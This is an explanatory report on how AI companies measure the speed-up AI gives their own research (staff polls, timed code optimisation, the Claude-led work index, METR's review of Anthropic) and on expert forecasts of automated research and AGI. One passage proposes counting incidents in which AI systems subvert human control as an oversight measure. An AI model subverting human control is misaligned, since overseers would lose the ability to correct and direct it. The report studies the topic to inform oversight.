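Companies can also ask their researchers how much AI helps. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

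The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. These figures came from informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered them very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't add up to the same gain for the company.

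METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report. Its objections included the sample size, the survey's wording, and people's poor judgement of such gains, which METR's own earlier research had found. The rise from 4 to 12 may still mean the newer models help more. But the polls differed, and people who have stopped writing code by hand may struggle to estimate how long the work would take without AI.

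### A 52-fold speed-up

One of Anthropic's measures relies on timed code rather than people's impressions. With each release, the company gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The new model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, so the test is a small automated search with a fast evaluator. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

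Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold speed-up as an estimate for real training, because the result depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Code can run 52 times faster only if at least 98 percent of its running time was avoidable. Production code that engineers have already tuned can be sped up much less, as AlphaEvolve's 1 percent saving in Gemini's training time suggests.

The comparison between models is more informative because they all had the same task. But speed-ups multiply, so the jump from 3x to 52x looks larger than it is. Opus 4's 3x speed-up is about 1.6 doublings, and Mythos Preview's 52x speed-up is about 5.7.

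In Anthropic's other strong results, as in its August study of alignment failures, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. In a test published in April 2026, agents had to find out how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of this gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing, but their result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

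### A test of research judgement

Anthropic has also tried to measure how well models choose the next step in research. It reviewed real sessions in which its researchers investigated open-ended problems with Claude, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. Given the work up to that point, several models each proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5's was judged better in 51 percent of comparisons, and Mythos Preview's in 64 percent.

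The choice of moments favours the models, because the person had done badly in each one. To check the judge for bias, Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments where the person's next step had been strong, and the models won only about 20 percent of those comparisons. If research consisted only of these two kinds of moment, about two thirds would have to be wrong turns for Mythos Preview to win half of all comparisons, which is more than any sensible research team makes.

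The rise from 51 to 64 percent is still valuable evidence, since it is one of very few series on research judgement. A model that gives better advice when a project is going wrong could be useful well before it can run the project. But the test covers only one step at a time, so it could miss failures like those in the Kirgis experiment, where agents working over several days abandoned ideas too early and settled for weak results.

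### Work that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any person involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as work that Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated its work using Slack messages and other internal records.

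In August, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5. The index is more useful for forecasting than lines of code because it covers more than coding and measures how much direction people give. But even at AL4, a person provides the task and supervises, while autonomous research also requires the system to identify the problem.

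A share of the work also doesn't determine how much faster the work goes. Suppose the shares refer to time, the work Claude leads goes ten times faster, and the work at AL2 or below doesn't speed up. With the same index, the company's work as a whole could go 1.5 times faster, if the AL3 work goes 1.2 times faster, or 2.2 times faster, if the AL3 work goes twice as fast.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the index, in which Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation is based on only seven months of data. Claude presumably took over the easiest work first, so later percentage points may be harder to gain than earlier ones.

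### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines such an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

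By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These figures measure input, so an agent that runs for eight hours and fails still adds a day to the total.

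OpenAI's success rates come closer to measuring output. An automated classifier sorted researchers' requests by how long a person would need to complete them and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. That is consistent with OpenAI's claim, because an intern works under direction, but it makes a success on this measure different from one in METR's time horizons, where nobody steps in to help. The data also exclude tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, which may well include the more open-ended ones.

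Naam reads OpenAI's data less favourably, concluding that the length of real research tasks its agents can handle has grown much more slowly than benchmarks imply. Both readings could be right, because success rates can rise within each range of task length while the length of the longest task the agents can handle hardly changes.

OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced into types of research work. The amount of text grew for every type between January and August, especially for technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total. Planning takes few words, so a count of text would make it look small even if agents did a lot of it. Still, the finding fits OpenAI's statement that people make the high-level planning decisions.

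### Large gains on one step

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that isn't sped up limits the overall gain, so a company can report large speed-ups on some tasks and modest progress overall. Suppose Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up applied to half the work of building a model, and the rest went at its old pace. The whole job would go 1/(0.5 + 0.5/52) = 1.96 times as fast. The table gives the overall speed-up for the three gains that Anthropic or its staff have reported.

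| Share of the work affected | 4 times faster | 12 times faster | 52 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.23 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| 50% | 1.60 | 1.85 | 1.96 |
| 75% | 2.29 | 3.20 | 3.78 |
| 90% | 3.08 | 5.71 | 8.52 |

If AI can do only 25 percent of research work, doing that part 52 times faster instead of 4 times faster barely speeds up research overall. Raising the share from 50 to 90 percent speeds it up far more, so forecasters should give more weight to how many kinds of task AI can do than to how fast it does them.

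As Claude wrote more code at Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August, and that people's attention now limits what the company gets from the agents. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Many now spend time building tools to keep track of agents, a kind of work that hardly existed before.

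Wilmers and colleagues also found that output per person, including sales closed and contracts processed, rose as employees adopted new tools. They followed the same employees over time, which gives better evidence than comparing keen users with reluctant ones. But people may adopt a tool when they have a lot of work that suits it, and processed contracts are much easier to count than research advances.

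Research is also limited by computing power, which faster coding doesn't increase. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company says its computing power had also grown a great deal. It also says computing power may become a more important limit as others disappear.

### The pace of progress as a whole

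The best way to avoid these problems is to measure how fast a company's models improve, since that depends on every step. METR tried this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It had access to scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, and about 15 interviews with staff.

METR judged from all its evidence that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise it. Its main evidence, which Mowshowitz quotes, is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

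A faster pace could have causes other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't one, but thinks others played a large role in late 2025. According to Infobae, METR attributes roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If that means 80 percent of the extra pace, and Anthropic is moving at twice its old rate overall, it would be moving at 1.2 times that rate without the added help from AI, which multiplies its pace by about 1.7. For overall accelerations of 1.3 and 3 times, AI's multiplier would be about 1.2 and 2.1, respectively.

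The pace of progress can therefore double without AI causing the doubling. Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling of its pace attributable to AI, and METR's central estimates don't clearly contradict that. But METR thought Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but says the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

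METR's estimate of a 2x speedup is also compatible with the 12x speedup that staff reported. If AI made people 12 times faster at 55 percent of the process and no faster at the rest, the whole process would go about twice as fast. The baselines differ too. Staff compared themselves with people who have no AI, while METR compared Anthropic with its own recent past, when engineers already used some AI.

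The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in research ability. Progress may also have been unusually slow from 2023 to 2025, which would make any later period look fast. But further automation could make the estimate too low for the coming year.

Outsiders face a harder problem because the result depends on models they can't test. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. The documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gives an estimate of 1.7 times. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

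METR also couldn't publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Both reasons are believable, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to models and free use of them.

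### Whether the acceleration can feed itself

If better models speed up research, the next models arrive sooner. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find. Suppose each new generation of models used to take 12 months, and AI now makes research twice as fast, so the next takes six. If that generation raises the speed-up to threefold but the following advance takes twice as much work, it will take eight months, and progress slows again. If the speed-up instead rises to fivefold, the same work will take under five months.

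METR saw no sign that algorithms, data or computing power would significantly hold back further progress at Anthropic within 12 months, and concluded that there is a significant risk of faster acceleration. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and it isn't confident in its current view. In interviews, staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, though there are some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon.

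One estimate of the current speed-up can't show whether the process is self-sustaining. If it is, the speed-up should rise from one generation to the next, after allowing for growth in computing power and staff. Detecting that rise would require repeating the same measurement on several dates with the same kinds of model included.

### Better measures

Toner and colleagues observe that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. They recommend collecting existing indicators more systematically and developing new ones, supported by carefully designed transparency rules. OpenAI has said that companies should be required to track their progress publicly.

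Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose specific measures beyond benchmarks. One is how researchers divide their time. If AI has taken over coding, they should spend more of it on work that still needs people, which would show where the bottleneck is. Another is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing, rather than staff. This should rise as machines replace labour, though it would also rise if companies ran larger experiments. A third is the number of incidents in which AI systems subvert human control, because a company could speed up its research while losing the ability to oversee it.

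Independent access would make any of these figures more credible. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to place outside evaluators inside the company with access comparable to its employees'. Such evaluators could check how a company classifies its work and whether it stops publishing a series when the numbers become inconvenient.

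They could also ask for experiments. A company could randomly assign similar research projects to teams with its newest model and teams limited to last year's, then compare how long each team took to produce a result that the company adopted. Slowing some teams down would be expensive, but the experiment would measure AI's effect on finished research without relying on counts of lines of code or estimates of how long the work would otherwise have taken.

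## Expert surveys and the record of past forecasts

Until a company runs such an experiment, whether more capable agents lead to faster research is largely a matter of judgement. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that studies how well people predict events, ran a small survey on this question.

### Eighteen forecasters on a threefold acceleration

METR and FRI asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in general forecasting contests, how likely AI progress was to triple in speed. The survey measured progress by "effective compute", which counts gains from both more computing power and better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold.

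The acceleration counts if effective compute grows by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. No single benchmark can compare models that far apart, so the definition relies on a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge the models' economic value.

The experts' median probability of acceleration was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. METR and FRI then asked both groups to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, which multiplies the odds by about 2.5, so they treat success on such projects as moderate evidence of acceleration. The experts' median rose only to 20.5 percent. They may already have expected AI to manage month-long projects, or they may doubt that this ability would speed up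 progress much, and we can't tell which from the medians.

Both groups therefore thought that even agents this capable would probably not bring a threefold acceleration in time. The deadline could explain part of their doubt. If agents reached that level only at the end of 2027, the last two-year period ending before 2029 would already be half over. If its first year had gone at the old pace, the second would need five years' worth of progress to triple the pace overall. A forecaster could therefore believe that such agents would speed up research this much and still give a low probability.

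Under a third condition, that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the experts surveyed thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The experts' forecasts depend a lot on the parts of a researcher's job that even a month-long project leaves out.

Neither group thought it would be very informative if AI beat people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, since many already expected this to happen by 2027. That view looks sensible now that Claude models have near-perfect scores on RE-Bench but no matching success on open research questions.

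With 18 participants, replacing one or two could have changed the medians noticeably. METR warns that the experts weren't representative of the field, that some answers differed by several orders of magnitude, and that participants may have understood the definitions differently.

### Other milestones and their dates

FRI also runs a much larger survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). In spring 2026 FRI asked the panel's members about artificial general intelligence (AGI). To meet FRI's demanding definition, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

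In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that it happens by 2050 and a 25 percent chance by 2039. Multiplying each of these by 80 percent gives an overall chance of very roughly 40 percent by 2050 and 20 percent by 2039. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance of agreement before 2100, with a median year of 2047.

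People who forecast a narrower milestone give much earlier dates. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at over 60 percent. His milestone is a system that could plausibly build its own successor autonomously. Such a system wouldn't have to outperform lawyers or accountants, so Clark's date and the panel's could both be right. His milestone also concerns what a system could do, and doesn't require any minimum speedup in research.

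Clark's evidence is mostly benchmarks. The best score on CORE-Bench, for example, rose from about 21.5 percent in 2024 to 95.5 percent in December 2025. On MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 16.9 to 64.4 percent in 16 months. He concludes that AI can automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but is less sure about research. He doubts that AI can invent radically new ideas yet, but argues that it may not need to, because the field mostly advances by making systems larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

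As a very preliminary sign that AI can push science forward, he cites mathematicians who had a Gemini model attempt about 700 of Erdős's problems. They got 13 solutions and considered one interesting. As weak evidence against his view, he notes that there has been no more impressive flash of insight in the ten years since AlphaGo's famous move. The mathematical results of late 2026 have weakened this doubt. A bigger gap in his argument is that it divides research into inspiration and hard work, but the agents in the Kirgis experiment failed mainly at a third thing, judging whether their results were good enough.

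Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Clark, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, published a paper in September 2026 on an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress would happen in months or less. They expect AI to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and say people should take seriously the possibility of full automation in that time. They give no probability for an explosion and think the productivity gains so far are too small to start one.

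Chan, Winter and colleagues base their argument about what could follow full automation on *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is below 1, new ideas get harder to find faster than AI's research labour grows, and progress fades. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates. Estimates from three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the researchers stress that the underlying data are limited. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. This result assumes full automation, while the METR pilot's participants had to consider whether and when automation would happen, so it doesn't contradict the low probabilities they gave.

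Small differences in wording can change forecast dates by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even with the same definition, reframing a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters use a practical definition of an automated coder, which a system meets if the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

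### Benchmark forecasts that were too low

Most of the forecasts that anyone can check are about benchmarks. The table shows three from surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). The first comes from a 2022 tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, whose forecasts FRI (2025) compared with what happened. The second comes from FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and the third from its spring 2026 survey.

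| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | Experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | Yes, in July 2025 |
| Best score in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems | Experts 14% | 33%, soon after the survey closed |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

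The Olympiad result alone wouldn't prove the forecasters wrong, since an event with a 2.3 percent probability sometimes happens. But experts and superforecasters in an earlier FRI study also underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Together the errors show a clear tendency to underestimate progress, although they aren't independent, because faster progress in language models would raise all the scores.

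GPT-5.2's advance in programming is smaller than it appears. The median expert hadn't expected a score of 33 percent until the end of 2030, but a reader of FRI's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a combined total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than that total.

The forecasters in the spring 2026 survey seem to have expected progress to slow down, but it hadn't by May. When the survey opened, the longest 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours. Reaching eight hours would take 2.4 more doublings, or 10 months at four months per doubling and 17 months at seven. Either rate gives a date in 2027, but the median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028.

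Even an extrapolation can be too cautious. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) projected from recent trends that AI could surpass its community of forecasters by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the platform's seasonal tournament for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. In July, FRI had found that AI systems were about level with superforecasters on its own question set. Neither result directly tests AI against Metaculus's professionals, but both suggest that the projected date for surpassing them was too late.

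*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. The scenario, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes AI companies automating their own research during 2027. The AI Futures Project graded it and found that progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and a later grading put the figure at about 75 percent. At those rates, a development predicted for two years after publication would take 37 or 32 months. That error is modest for such an aggressive forecast, and much smaller than the error in a forecast of 2050 would have been if the scenario had been right. But the gradings came before the point at which the scenario has research being automated, so they mainly test its predictions about the period leading up to that.

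### The much shorter record on research

If benchmark forecasts have underestimated progress mainly on tasks with a fast evaluator, their repeated failure does not justify predicting an earlier date for autonomous research. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives an unusually specific example of this kind of error. Its author had expected AI's time horizon on easily checked software tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thinks it is about 20 times as long and that well over 100 times is plausible.

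So AI beat this forecaster's expectations most where results were easiest to check. According to the same post, there is still reason to expect autonomous AI research somewhat sooner, because AI that is more useful for engineering speeds up AI progress. The forecaster had expected progress to be slower in 2026 than in 2025 and now expects it to be faster.

Very few forecasts about research have come due. Simon and Newell's ten-year prediction of an important new theorem was far too early. OpenAI says it met its target of an automated research intern by September 2026, but it also chose the definition and judged the result. The median expert on LEAP gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI claims to have solved a case of one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. If the solution covers what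 the prize requires and mathematicians accept it, that forecast could be resolved many years early.

Older forecasts of general AI can't be judged yet either. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted it would arrive in the late 2020s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In 2020, Ajeya Cotra based her forecast on the computation needed to train something like a human brain, and her median was 2050.

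Metaculus has the longest public series of forecast dates for general AI. Sarma and colleagues report that its estimates fell from about 50 years away to about five. More recently, the dates have moved later while benchmark scores kept rising. These trends can be consistent, because a date that slips by six months over the course of a year is still six months closer. Some of the questions also require robotics abilities and resolve only when AI meets every requirement, so rapid gains in mathematics and programming may hardly affect their dates.

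The METR pilot's question remains open. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled doesn't settle it because the estimate covers only one company and uses a different measure and baseline. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that there is no agreed measure of the automation of AI research. Without one, forecasters who disagreed about the same year can each claim to have been right.

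### How much the surveys add

Surveys can provide estimates for the parts of the inference that have no data. No benchmark measures how much faster research would go if agents could handle month-long projects, but forecasters can estimate it. Their answers show whether they disagree about what AI will be able to do or about what effects those capabilities would have.

Experts' answers are a weak check on capability trends because the experts have seen the same charts. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Four brought up the growing length of tasks AI can complete as a way to track progress, and 17 described much the same path, from coding assistants to autonomous AI developers. If those 17 drew their conclusion from the same evidence, their agreement is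 far weaker support than 17 separate pieces of evidence would be.

Their predictions diverged after that point, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at leading AI companies. Company staff see unreleased models and internal data, which could make them better informed. They also have a stake in the outcome, and people who expect fast progress may be more likely to join such companies. The interviews can't separate these explanations. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25. They found some of those they invited by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion", so the sample probably overrepresents people with strong views on the subject.

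Experts also disagree widely, which average forecasts do not show. About half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues note that even people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, states that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

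Even careful surveys can be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first presented the answers to a question about future scenarios as the probabilities of those scenarios. The question had asked people to predict how others would later judge events, and FRI corrected the post after readers noticed the error. The AGI question has a similar form, since it asks when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which could be well after AGI first exists.

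Forecasters who do well on ordinary questions may not do well on conditional ones like those in the METR pilot. In FRI's tests, about a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers can't easily run the same check on people's answers about month-long projects, because those answers can be scored only if the condition comes true.

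Measurement could replace some of the judgement. On 30 November 2026 METR described a pilot in which it randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. The task has a fast evaluator, so it tests engineering more than research judgement. But if METR repeated the experiment with each new generation of models, and with more open-ended tasks, forecasters could predict the results and learn within months how accurate they were.
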